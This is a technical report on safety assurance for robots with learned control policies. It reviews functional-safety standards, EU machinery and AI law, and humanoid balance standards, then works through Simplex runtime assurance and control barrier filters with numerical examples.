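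In May 2024, the committee dropped its plan for a single document and split it into requirements, guidance and examples, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The comment period for the draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft, an early version on which national bodies comment. If IEC publishes its new edition first, that edition will refer developers of Class II safety functions to requirements that have not yet been published.

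CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, addresses machine learning mainly by adding clarifications and guidance.

### Performance limits in cars

Carmakers have separate standards for systems that break and systems that work as designed but not well enough. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers what it calls the safety of the intended functionality, including hazards caused by the limited performance of a sensor or algorithm. A camera system that overlooks a pedestrian against a low sun may be limited in this way without malfunctioning, and the policy that mistakes a worker's hand for a cup has the same kind of problem.

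Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For a known hazardous scenario, they improve the function or restrict its use, for example by barring automated driving in heavy rain. They also test to find hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. They aim to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, since no amount of testing can show that the system never makes a mistake.

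ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, applies both ideas to AI, covering malfunctions as well as insufficient performance. It addresses safety requirements, data quality, architecture, testing and the evidence for an overall safety argument. BSI notes that it drew on TR 5469. ISO (2026) lists proposals from February 2026 for two new parts, one on definitions and one on general requirements.

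Robot developers can borrow the method, although neither document applies to robots. They could treat mirrored doors or transparent objects as known hazardous conditions and keep the robot away from them. Searching for unknown conditions is likely to be harder, because a household robot that follows spoken instructions has no defined task comparable to driving on public roads.

### The dispute over AI inside safety functions

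Many engineers would keep learned components out of safety functions. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British engineering institution, explains that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system behaves deterministically and safely across all its functions, and that AI development does not use the methods the standards recommend. The guide does not reject AI, but calls for alternative safety arguments and advises precaution where the consequences could be severe and uncertainty remains.

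The alternative argument would have to be largely statistical. TR 5469 accepts that tests cannot set a hard upper limit on a model's error rate. They can give a confidence interval, provided the test data resemble what the robot will meet in use. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, testers need

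$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05, \qquad T \ge \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

At the least strict end of PL d, λ is one dangerous failure per million hours, so the test must run for three million hours without one. Running around the clock, one robot would need about 340 years, and 1,000 robots would need about four months. Engineers cannot calculate a network's failure rate from its parts, as they can for a relay circuit, because no part of a network has a known rate of misjudgement. A retrained network would also need new evidence, since its errors may have changed.

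TR 5469 suggests making rare but serious events more common in the test data than in practice. This makes testing more efficient, but testers must then estimate how often each event actually occurs to calculate an hourly rate.

Supporters of allowing AI in safety functions can reply that conventional methods may not be adequate for some of them. Flehmig and colleagues keep their own models out of the safety function, but acknowledge that a conventional controller may not process camera images reliably. A typical safety laser scanner monitors a single flat plane, so it can miss a hand reaching over that plane, and its low failure rate does not include such misses. A neural network that processes camera images might prevent more injuries even with a higher error rate.

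Developers can also cite runtime monitoring as evidence of safety. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that detects failures of an AI component in a car and brings the car to a safe state. Under this proposal, assessors applying ISO 26262 could give credit to the verifiable monitor instead of trusting the AI. The paper calls this a "clear, defensible, and auditable path" to certification, but it depends on how many failures the monitor catches. If the AI component makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 hours, the monitor has to catch 99.9% of them to leave one uncaught mistake every million hours. To support that figure, developers would need data on the component's real mistakes, including kinds they haven't seen yet.

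On present evidence, the case for keeping AI out of safety functions is stronger where scanners, speed limits and conventional stops can control the hazard. A robot that has to recognise people in clutter, and for which only cameras are suitable, may not have that option. Its developers would have to restrict where it works or produce the statistical evidence.

A network can also reduce risk without the safety case depending on it. It could slow the arm when it detects someone approaching, while a scanner triggers the protective stop at the full separation distance. If the network fails to detect the person, the scanner still stops the arm in time. This arrangement fits level C, which includes AI that reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical. But if the designer shortens the scanner's distance because the network usually slows the arm first, the network becomes part of the safety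 function and needs the same evidence as any other AI at level A1.

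## Laws and draft standards for learning and self-balancing robots

The law determines whether a manufacturer has to show such evidence to anyone outside the company, because ISO 10218 and similar standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and includes rules for machine learning. The law also covers robots that need active control to stay upright, but the detailed standards do not yet.

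### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The regulation's binding technical requirements are the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III. They set goals, for example that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and leave the method to the manufacturer. Manufacturers usually follow harmonised standards, but they may use another method if they demonstrate in the technical file that it meets the goals.

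Sellers may continue to supply machines that reached the market under the old directive. The regulation excludes machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories and household appliances that fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. It does not define "household appliance", so a company selling a kitchen robot could argue that the regulation does not apply. Home use alone does not exempt a machine, because the EU expects manufacturers to allow for consumers' inexperience with machinery.

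### Learned components that need an outside assessor

Most manufacturers assess their own machines and attach the CE mark to declare that the machines comply with EU law. For the six product categories in Part A of Annex I, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. The body examines the design, the manufacturer's quality system or each machine.

Two of the six categories concern machine learning. One covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A safety component is sold separately and can be software alone. The other covers systems of the same kind that a manufacturer builds into its own machine.

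| Component | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Learned policy outside the safety functions | The manufacturer |
| Laser scanner or safety PLC, sold separately | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements and it followed them; otherwise a notified body |
| Self-evolving network that performs a safety function, sold separately or built in | A notified body |

When a network is built into a robot, the notified body assesses only that system, not the rest of the robot. A robot maker that buys a certified component does not need a second certificate to install it.

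The policy's category depends on its role in the manufacturer's risk assessment. Under the European Union's definition, as in the standards, a policy performs a safety function if the manufacturer relies on it to steer the robot around people, but not if a scanner and a safety controller provide that protection.

### Networks frozen after training

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". This matters because many robots run networks whose parameters stay fixed between updates.

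Some of the wording suggests that the term does not cover frozen networks. Annex III refers to hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life and to a learning phase in which the machine might change its own settings, and a frozen network has neither. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, also exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving".

However, that exemption also requires the software to be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which describes a trained network poorly. The recitals justify outside assessment on the grounds of dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network has at least the first two. Intertek (2025), a certification company, concludes that most learned components count as self-evolving, including policies frozen after reinforcement learning, because it considers the evolution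 to happen during training and show in operation. Intertek sells assessments, so it has an interest in this reading.

The broad reading fits the stated reasons for the rule better, but the word "self-evolving" favors the narrow one, because "machine learning" alone would have covered every trained model. The Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026) is overseeing an official guide, and one of the subgroups drafting it deals with AI. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission planned to publish the guide in the fourth quarter of 2026, and draft chapters on some requirements appeared in October. Until official guidance settles the point, a cautious manufacturer would have a notified body assess any safety function that uses a frozen network.

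The dispute probably makes little difference for a separately sold camera system that detects people. Part B of Annex I also lists devices that detect people, and manufacturers may assess Part B products themselves only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that no harmonised standard under the regulation covers AI yet, so a notified body would have to assess the camera system on either reading. But because Part B applies to devices sold separately, a robot maker that builds the same frozen network into its own robot seems to need a notified body only on the broad reading.

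The definition also affects policies that perform no safety function. For self-evolving control systems designed to work with varying levels of autonomy, Annex III adds three requirements:

- The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that these records last for one year.
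- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

A safety controller can enforce the movement space with the same virtual planes that bound an ordinary robot arm's workspace. The "defined task" is harder to enforce for a robot that follows spoken instructions. A manufacturer could define the task as a list of permitted objects and actions, but a speed limiter can't detect that the robot has picked up an unlisted object.

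### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was originally due to apply to many of the same robots alongside the machinery rules. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, largely removed that overlap. The AI Act's duties, such as those on risk management, training data and human oversight, no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

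EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them, and that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Unless the Commission acts early, the Machinery Regulation will apply to robots for about eighteen months without these additions. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards under the AI Act, once they are available, to show that their AI meets Annex III.

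The AI Act still determines which systems are high-risk and will therefore have to meet the new requirements. An AI system in a robot is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and if the law also requires an outside assessment of the product. The Machinery Regulation determines when a robot needs that assessment, so the meaning of "self-evolving" also affects whether the AI system is high-risk. On the narrow reading, a frozen network that a manufacturer builds into its own robot could avoid both assessment by a notified body and the new AI requirements.

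The European Union's amended Act defines safety components broadly. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that moves a strong arm near people could therefore count as a safety component even if its only purpose is to put cups away. It would be high-risk only if an outside assessment were also mandatory.

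### Robots that have to keep their balance

BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, a page on a proposed standard, explains why none of three international standards fully covers a humanoid that works in a factory.

| Standard | Subject | Reason it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Does not cover risks from moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes robots with actively controlled stability |
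| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Does not cover industrial workplaces |

These gaps reflect how earlier robots were built. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the finding of a study group at IEEE, the engineering association, that most robot safety standards assume a base that is fixed or stable without active balancing. Humanoids don't fit that assumption, and the average model in the group's survey, at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, is heavy enough to hurt someone if it falls.

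The only exception the group found was R15.08-1, an American standard for industrial mobile robots, which does not restrict how the robot moves. But its stability tests cover only loads that are too heavy or too far from the base. ISO 13482, which would apply to a humanoid in a home, would not help much either. It requires designers to minimise instability, but refers to wheelchair standards for testing.

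Prather and Keller also argue that Performance Levels are poorly suited to balance. A relay has a failure rate per hour, while a robot's chance of staying upright depends on its posture, the floor and how hard someone bumps into it. To meet the weak end of PL d, a humanoid must fall less than once in a million hours. If people bump into it once in every eight-hour shift, fewer than one bump in 125,000 can make it fall. If people bump into the same robot once an hour, the limit becomes one in a million.

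The group recommends adding the analysis of performance limits that carmakers do under ISO 21448. It also calls for standard balance tests, which did not exist in September 2025. In the meantime, it would let companies gain experience with humanoids around people, but it wants an accepted safety standard before anyone deploys them among the public or untrained people.

EU law has no comparable gap, because the Machinery Regulation covers machinery in general, but its requirements are awkward for balancing robots. Under Annex III, a machine must be stable enough not to fall, and if its shape does not provide enough stability, the manufacturer must include a means of anchoring it. A walking robot cannot do its job if it is anchored to the floor. A power failure must also not create a hazardous situation. Where the state of the art cannot meet these goals, EU law requires the manufacturer to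 come as close as possible. A humanoid can therefore be lawful, but no harmonised standard for balancing robots defines how close the manufacturer must come.

ISO's draft standard ISO/CD 25785-1 covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels, and with or without arms. It applies only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It excludes home robots and robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely. A second part will cover complete applications, including the integration of the robot into its workplace.

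In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20). ISO has announced no publication date. The draft still has to go through a public enquiry and normally a final vote, so publication before 2027 is very unlikely. Work on a planned European version, prEN ISO 25785-1, began on 9 January 2026. If the EU lists that version in its Official Journal, manufacturers could use it to show that a balancing robot meets the requirements it covers.

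### Voluntary standards in the United States and China

The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the American robotics trade association, plans a technical report on balancing robots, R15.108. Like ISO/IEC TR 5469, it would not bind manufacturers.

OSHA, the US federal workplace safety agency, has no regulation specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Inspectors can use a voluntary standard as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard and had a feasible way to reduce it. The hazard of a falling humanoid is easy to recognise, but inspectors have no dedicated standard to use as evidence of a feasible way to reduce it. The duty applies to the employer that uses the robot, and no federal agency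 has to approve the design before sale.

China published a framework of standards for humanoid robots in 2026 that includes a part on safety and ethics. Inclusion in the framework does not make a standard compulsory. Chinese law separates mandatory national standards (prefix GB) from recommended ones (GB/T), so manufacturers have to check the status of each standard.

### Replacing the policy but not the safety controller

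Suppose a developer sends a new learned policy to robots already in use and leaves the safety controller unchanged. Under the Machinery Regulation, the robots need a new conformity assessment if the update is a "substantial modification". The European Union sets three conditions, and the update must meet all of them:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
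- The robot now needs additional guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or it needs additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

An update that only improves the robot's grip on cups would normally fail the second condition. A policy that starts to handle kitchen knives creates a new hazard, but the existing protection may be enough if the robot always stops before anyone can reach it. If the robot instead relies on contact limits measured with a cup, it would need new protection, probably including changes to the safety controller. A developer cannot avoid reassessment by leaving the controller unchanged, because the third condition depends on what protection the robot needs, not on what the developer changed.

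The first condition lets manufacturers plan for updates. The European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover future software the manufacturer already foresees. A plan would be more convincing if it fixed the tools, objects, speeds and locations that future policies may use, and tested each policy against those limits. Just announcing that new policies will follow seems too vague. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes "slow progress" on guidance about substantial modification after two meetings.

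Anyone other than the manufacturer who substantially modifies a robot takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. An integrator that installs its own control policy could therefore become responsible for the robot's conformity, although a consumer who modifies a robot for personal use would not. Even if a policy update is not a substantial modification, the original manufacturer must make sure that new units sold with it meet the requirements.

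Balancing robots are more likely to need reassessment. If the new policy controls walking, it may make falls more likely, and the third condition explicitly covers measures for stability. An unchanged safety controller that limits arm speed does not prevent falls caused by a worse gait.

The AI Act does not require a new assessment for a policy that is not high-risk. For high-risk products that the Act still regulates directly, the European Union exempts models already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission has yet to decide whether the corresponding machinery rules will work the same way. If an update replaces a network that a notified body has certified as part of a safety function, the manufacturer should expect to return to that body, because the certificate covers a particular design.

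An integrator that follows ISO 10218 should revisit the risk assessment whenever a new control policy changes the task program or workpieces, even when the law does not require it. In the United States there is no federal approval to renew, but an employer whose updated robot moves faster or carries sharper tools must still address any recognised hazard that results. In China, the need for reassessment depends on whether a mandatory standard or certification scheme covers the robot.

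## Proofs for switching to a backup controller

A developer who retrains a robot's policy would like to keep the safety argument made for the old one. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University had a similar aim for conventional control software when they developed the Simplex architecture. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to change a controller safely while the machine is running. The same design can be used to prove mathematically that a robot with a learned policy stays safe whatever commands the policy issues, provided that several assumptions about the robot and its sensors hold.

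### Using simplicity to control complexity

Simplex is based on "using simplicity to control complexity", in the words of Lui Sha, one of its developers. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains this principle with two sorting programs. Engineers have verified the slow one but cannot verify the fast one. The fast program can rearrange a list but cannot add, delete or alter any item. A quick check then determines whether the list is in order. If the fast program is late or its answer is wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

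Robot commands are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only whether a simple, trusted controller could still take over after the robot has carried out the command. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

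On a robot with learned control, the policy is the untrusted controller and normally drives the robot. The backup controller is simple enough to verify, and may do nothing except brake. In every control period, a decision module chooses which of the two controls the robot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes Simplex for robots that use large pretrained models, stresses that the backup need not be able to do the policy's job.

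Engineers call Simplex and related designs runtime assurance. These designs include filters that correct commands with barrier functions and the system that pulls F-16 fighters up when they are about to hit the ground.

### The recoverable set

A robot that has not hit anything yet may already be unable to avoid a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which no controller can stop in time. The decision module therefore has to keep the robot inside a smaller set of states, the recoverable set, from which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely.

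For a backup that only brakes, a robot moving at speed v towards an obstacle at distance d is in this set if

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where b is its braking deceleration. The set depends on the backup as well as the robot, so a backup that can also steer around obstacles may have a larger one.

The recoverable set R must have two properties. It contains no unsafe state, and if the robot is in R and the backup controls it for the next period, the robot stays in R. The decision module follows one rule. At the start of each period it works out every state the robot could reach during that period under the policy, and it leaves the policy in control only if all of those states are in R. The proof that the robot never becomes unsafe takes three steps:

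1. The robot starts in R.
2. Suppose it is in R at the start of some period. If the module leaves the policy in control, the check has already established that the robot will stay in R. If the module switches, the backup keeps the robot in R. In both cases the robot is in R when the next period starts.
3. Step 2 applies to every period in turn, so the robot never leaves R, and R contains no unsafe state.

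This proof depends on the policy only for the states it could bring about in one period. The motors limit those states, so the proof still holds after retraining. However, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each kind of system.

### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose a mobile robot is driving towards a wall at 1.5 metres per second. It can brake at 2 m/s², and its policy can accelerate it at up to 1 m/s². The control period is 0.1 seconds. If the module leaves the policy in control for one more period and the policy accelerates as hard as it can, the robot covers

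$$1.5 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.155 \text{ metres}$$

and reaches 1.6 metres per second. It then needs

$$\frac{1.6^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.64 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The module must therefore switch to the backup once the wall is 0.795 metres away. Braking immediately from 1.5 metres per second would take 0.5625 metres, so allowing the policy one more period costs about 23 centimetres.

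At 0.8 metres, the module may still leave the policy in control. In the worst case, the robot is 0.645 metres from the wall at the next check and moving at 1.6 metres per second. Accelerating for another period and then braking would require 0.8875 metres, so the module switches to the backup controller, which stops the robot half a centimetre from the wall.

This resembles calculating the separation distance for a protective stop, where braking is the backup. In Simplex, the same reasoning also covers backups that steer, land a drone or follow a planned escape route.

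### Handing control back

In the original design, the untrusted controller stayed off after a switch until a person re-enabled it. Manual re-enabling is impractical for a robot whose policy makes frequent small mistakes. But if the module returns control while the robot is barely inside the recoverable set, the policy may immediately trigger another switch.

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) let the learned policy regain control only when the robot is well inside the set. They tested this on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The backup takes over if the policy's next command would leave the rover unable to stop at least 0.2 metres from an obstacle. With their settings, the policy regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another switch to the backup for four periods.

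While the backup is in control, Neural Simplex also retrains the policy. It simulates what the policy would have done and gives a large penalty to commands from which the backup could not have recovered. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the policy without a backup from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it issued an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it issued one in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. Retraining therefore makes switches rarer, but the backup is still needed because eight failures in 1,000 would be far too many for a robot without one.

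In an experiment with a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained policies on the replacements. These policies issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests, while policies trained with penalties never did. A policy that has learned only from corrected commands may therefore depend on the correction.

*SOTER*, by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, presents a programming framework for mobile robots. Its compiler generates the decision module, which checks two periods ahead instead of one because the backup also runs only at intervals and must act at least once before the robot can leave the safe region. For the robot approaching the wall, this would raise the switching distance from 0.795 to about 1.04 metres. The module returns control from the backup when no command could take the robot out of the safe region within two periods.

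SOTER also lets developers combine several such modules. On a drone, one module checked the planned route, another controlled the flight between waypoints, and a third landed the drone if the battery might otherwise run out. Desai and colleagues proved that if each module satisfies its own guarantee, the whole system satisfies all of them.

### Working without a verified backup

The proof requires a verified backup controller, which can be hard to produce for a robot with complicated dynamics. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, complain that many studies assume that one exists, although the guarantee is lost without it.

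*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking individual plans instead of the backup as a whole. In each period, the backup proposes a plan, which is a sequence of commands that begins with the policy's next command and ends in a condition that stays safe forever. For the robot near the wall, the plan might be "carry out the policy's command for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a standstill". The decision module simulates the plan and, if it is safe, stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module continues with the plan it stored earlier.

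The proof has the same form as before. The robot starts with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the robot always has one to follow. A poor backup controller makes the robot less useful but not less safe. Safety depends instead on the decision module, which must be correct and needs an accurate model of the robot.

In one simulation, 12 robots on a circle had to swap sides while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The module rejected ten proposed plans, and all the robots arrived, with a smallest separation of 1.724 units.

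A second simulation used F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. Neural networks for collision avoidance served as the unverified backup. The module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, about 460 metres.

| Aircraft | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

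With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone caused much wider detours. The 15-aircraft result is impressive as a test of the logic, since neither controller was reliable, but a half-foot margin is meaningful only in a simulation that matches the module's model exactly. Computing time could also be a problem. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so if it had to simulate 15 in turn, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in each two-second control period.

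### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

The proofs are valid, but each rests on assumptions that a real robot can violate. Suppose the module again measures 0.8 metres to the wall and allows one more period of full acceleration. If every assumption holds, the robot stops just in time. Each row of the table describes a case where one assumption fails and the others hold.

| Assumption | What goes wrong | Room left when braking starts | Room needed | Speed at impact |
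|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | A slippery floor reduces braking to 1.5 m/s² | 0.645 m | 0.85 m | 0.8 m/s |
| Worst-case timing | The backup starts 0.1 s late | 0.48 m | 0.72 m | 1.0 m/s |
| True state | The sensor overstates the distance by 0.2 m | 0.445 m | 0.64 m | 0.9 m/s |
| Working brakes | Half the braking force is missing | 0.645 m | 1.28 m | 1.1 m/s |

In the sensing case, the wall is actually 0.6 metres away. The robot could still stop if it braked at once, which takes 0.5625 metres. The module correctly follows its rule and leaves the policy in control, so the robot misses its last chance to stop before the wall. The proof's logic is sound, but the module's calculation used the wrong position for the robot.

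If engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.2 metres, they can restore the guarantee by switching at a measured distance of 0.995 metres. More generally, the module can check every state consistent with the measurements. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots with uncertain positions and speeds, and the calculation took about 1.5 milliseconds. Both methods need a firm upper limit on the error. A laser scanner may have one for ordinary surfaces, but a camera network that misses a glass door can be wrong by several metres, which is more than any practical margin can cover.

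Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers know the robot's full state, and Desai and colleagues assume trusted estimates with known error bounds. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses perception errors by extending Simplex from control to perception, using diverse algorithms or sensors to reduce shared errors. That could make missed obstacles rarer, but the controller's proof would still depend on how well the combined system detects them.

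Timing caused the clearest failure in the experiments. Desai and colleagues flew a simulated drone for 104 hours. A backup took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched to the backup, but the computer did not run it soon enough. If the 109 successes don't include these crashes, the backup was too late in about a quarter of the dangerous situations. They expect a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, to prevent such crashes. Sha lists timeliness among the properties that engineers must verify, along with protection of the backup from faults in the untrusted software.

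The other two assumptions concern the physical robot. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that damage can change how a robot moves, so a backup designed for the intact machine may not work. Engineers can allow for some variation by calculating with the worst floor and heaviest load they expect, but this method can't cover total brake failure. For hardware faults in the brakes or the safety controller, the proof has to rely on the Performance Level of those components.

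The example also assumes the wall stays still. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, they cover 1.44 metres during the last control period and the 0.8 seconds of braking, so the switching distance grows from 0.795 to about 2.2 metres.

### Whether switching is too conservative

With a switching distance of 2.2 metres, the policy would rarely be in control in a small kitchen. A fair objection to Simplex is that a robot which keeps handing control to a conservative backup is safe but not very useful. The theorem for Black-Box Simplex doesn't rule this out, since a module that rejected every new plan would satisfy it. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which shows that the policy stays in control throughout if its commands are always recoverable and the backup and module never miss a safe plan.

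Real systems fall short of that ideal, partly because the module allows for the worst command the policy could give. Checking the actual command can shorten the switching distance. For the robot near the wall, the distance falls from 0.795 to 0.7125 metres if the policy has commanded it to hold its speed and the motors carry out that command accurately.

The backup may also take over unnecessarily because the calculated recoverable set is smaller than the real one. The exact set is hard to calculate for complicated motion, so engineers underestimate it for safety. Maderbacher and colleagues expand the known set during operation. When the policy tries to enter a state outside it, the backup takes over and the system tries to prove that the state is recoverable. If the proof succeeds, the system adds the state to the set and does not intervene there again. If it fails, the system looks for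 a short sequence of commands that would make the state recoverable.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses several backup controllers instead of one, since each can recover from states that the others cannot. It tests the design on a real mobile robot with a policy trained by imitation. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. That leaves plenty of time, but the slowest measured check took almost 150 times as long as the average, and a proof needs a true upper limit on the time, not just a measured maximum.

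The loss in performance can be moderate. In one of SOTER's drone tests, a lap took 10 seconds with the unsafe controller alone, 24 with the backup alone and 14 when the system switched between them. In the 104-hour simulation, the untrusted controllers were in control more than 96% of the time.

Groups of robots fare worse if one conflict makes all of them switch than if only the robots involved do. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues found that when 13 simulated robots all switched together, they kept alternating between policy and backup, and none reached its destination. When only the robots involved in a conflict switched, about 94% arrived. With 16 robots, 59% did, so crowding still reduced the share that arrived.

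A single robot can also switch back and forth between its learned policy and its backup controller without making progress. In *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026) measure how far a robot is from completing its task and treat any setback from the policy's last action as a debt. The backup must make more progress than the largest possible debt before the policy regains control. Each cycle then brings the robot closer to its goal by at least a fixed amount, so the number of switches is finite. In 24 trials with a 6,000-kilogram robot on asphalt and soft ground, the backup took control eight times and returned it each time. The proof assumes exact knowledge of the robot's state, and Shahna and colleagues do not claim to have verified the proof's conditions for the physical machine.

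These results largely answer the objection for robots in open spaces with good sensors. Near people, the remedy is to slow the robot down, as with a protective stop. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot in the example doesn't need to switch to the backup controller until it is 0.145 metres from a wall, or about 0.8 metres from a person walking towards it.

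## Proofs for correcting each command

A safety filter checks each of the policy's commands against a mathematical condition and, if a command fails, sends the motors the nearest command that passes. Switching to the backup controller discards the policy's command entirely, even when a slightly gentler version would have been safe. Engineers have three main ways of writing the filter's condition, each with a proof that holds for any policy.

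### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, written h, assigns a number to every state of the robot. The number is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. As with the recoverable set, a state counts as safe only if the robot can still avoid a collision. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. In its simplest form, the filter must ensure that

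$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate of fall, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. Some earlier versions did not let h fall anywhere, which would have kept a robot from ever approaching a shelf.

The proof is short. A quantity that falls at exactly the rate αh decays exponentially, so one that never falls faster satisfies

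$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative, so the robot never leaves the safe set. The theorem requires that in every safe state, at least one command the robot can execute meets the condition. Most of the practical difficulty is in finding such an h.

To choose a command, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$\min_u \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

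Here u is the list of motor commands. If the policy's command already meets the condition, the solution is that command. For many robots, the motion depends linearly on the motor commands, so this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

### A filter for the robot near the wall

Take the robot from the Simplex example, which brakes at up to b = 2 m/s², accelerates at up to 1 m/s² and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. At distance d from the wall and speed v, a natural choice for h is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

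$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

If the commanded acceleration is u, the distance falls at rate v and the speed changes at rate u. Therefore

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{v\,u}{b}$$

and the condition becomes

$$u \le \frac{b\,(\alpha h - v)}{v}$$

At 1.5 metres from the wall and 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 0.5625 metres to stop, so h is 0.9375. With α = 1 per second, the right-hand side is −0.75, so the robot must brake at 0.75 m/s² or harder. With α = 2 per second, it may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s². The limit is −b, or full braking, at h = 0 and less strict when h is positive. The robot can therefore always stay within the limit, so h meets the theorem's requirement.

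The next table shows the trade-off in choosing α. The last two columns describe a robot whose policy commands 1.5 metres per second all the way to the wall.

| α (per second) | Acceleration limit at 1.5 m and 1.5 m/s | Distance at which the filter starts to slow the robot | Hardest braking on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 m/s² | 2.06 m | 0.8 m/s² |
| 2 | +0.5 m/s² | 1.31 m | 1.3 m/s² |
| 10 | No effect, since the limit exceeds what the motors can do | 0.71 m | 2.0 m/s² |

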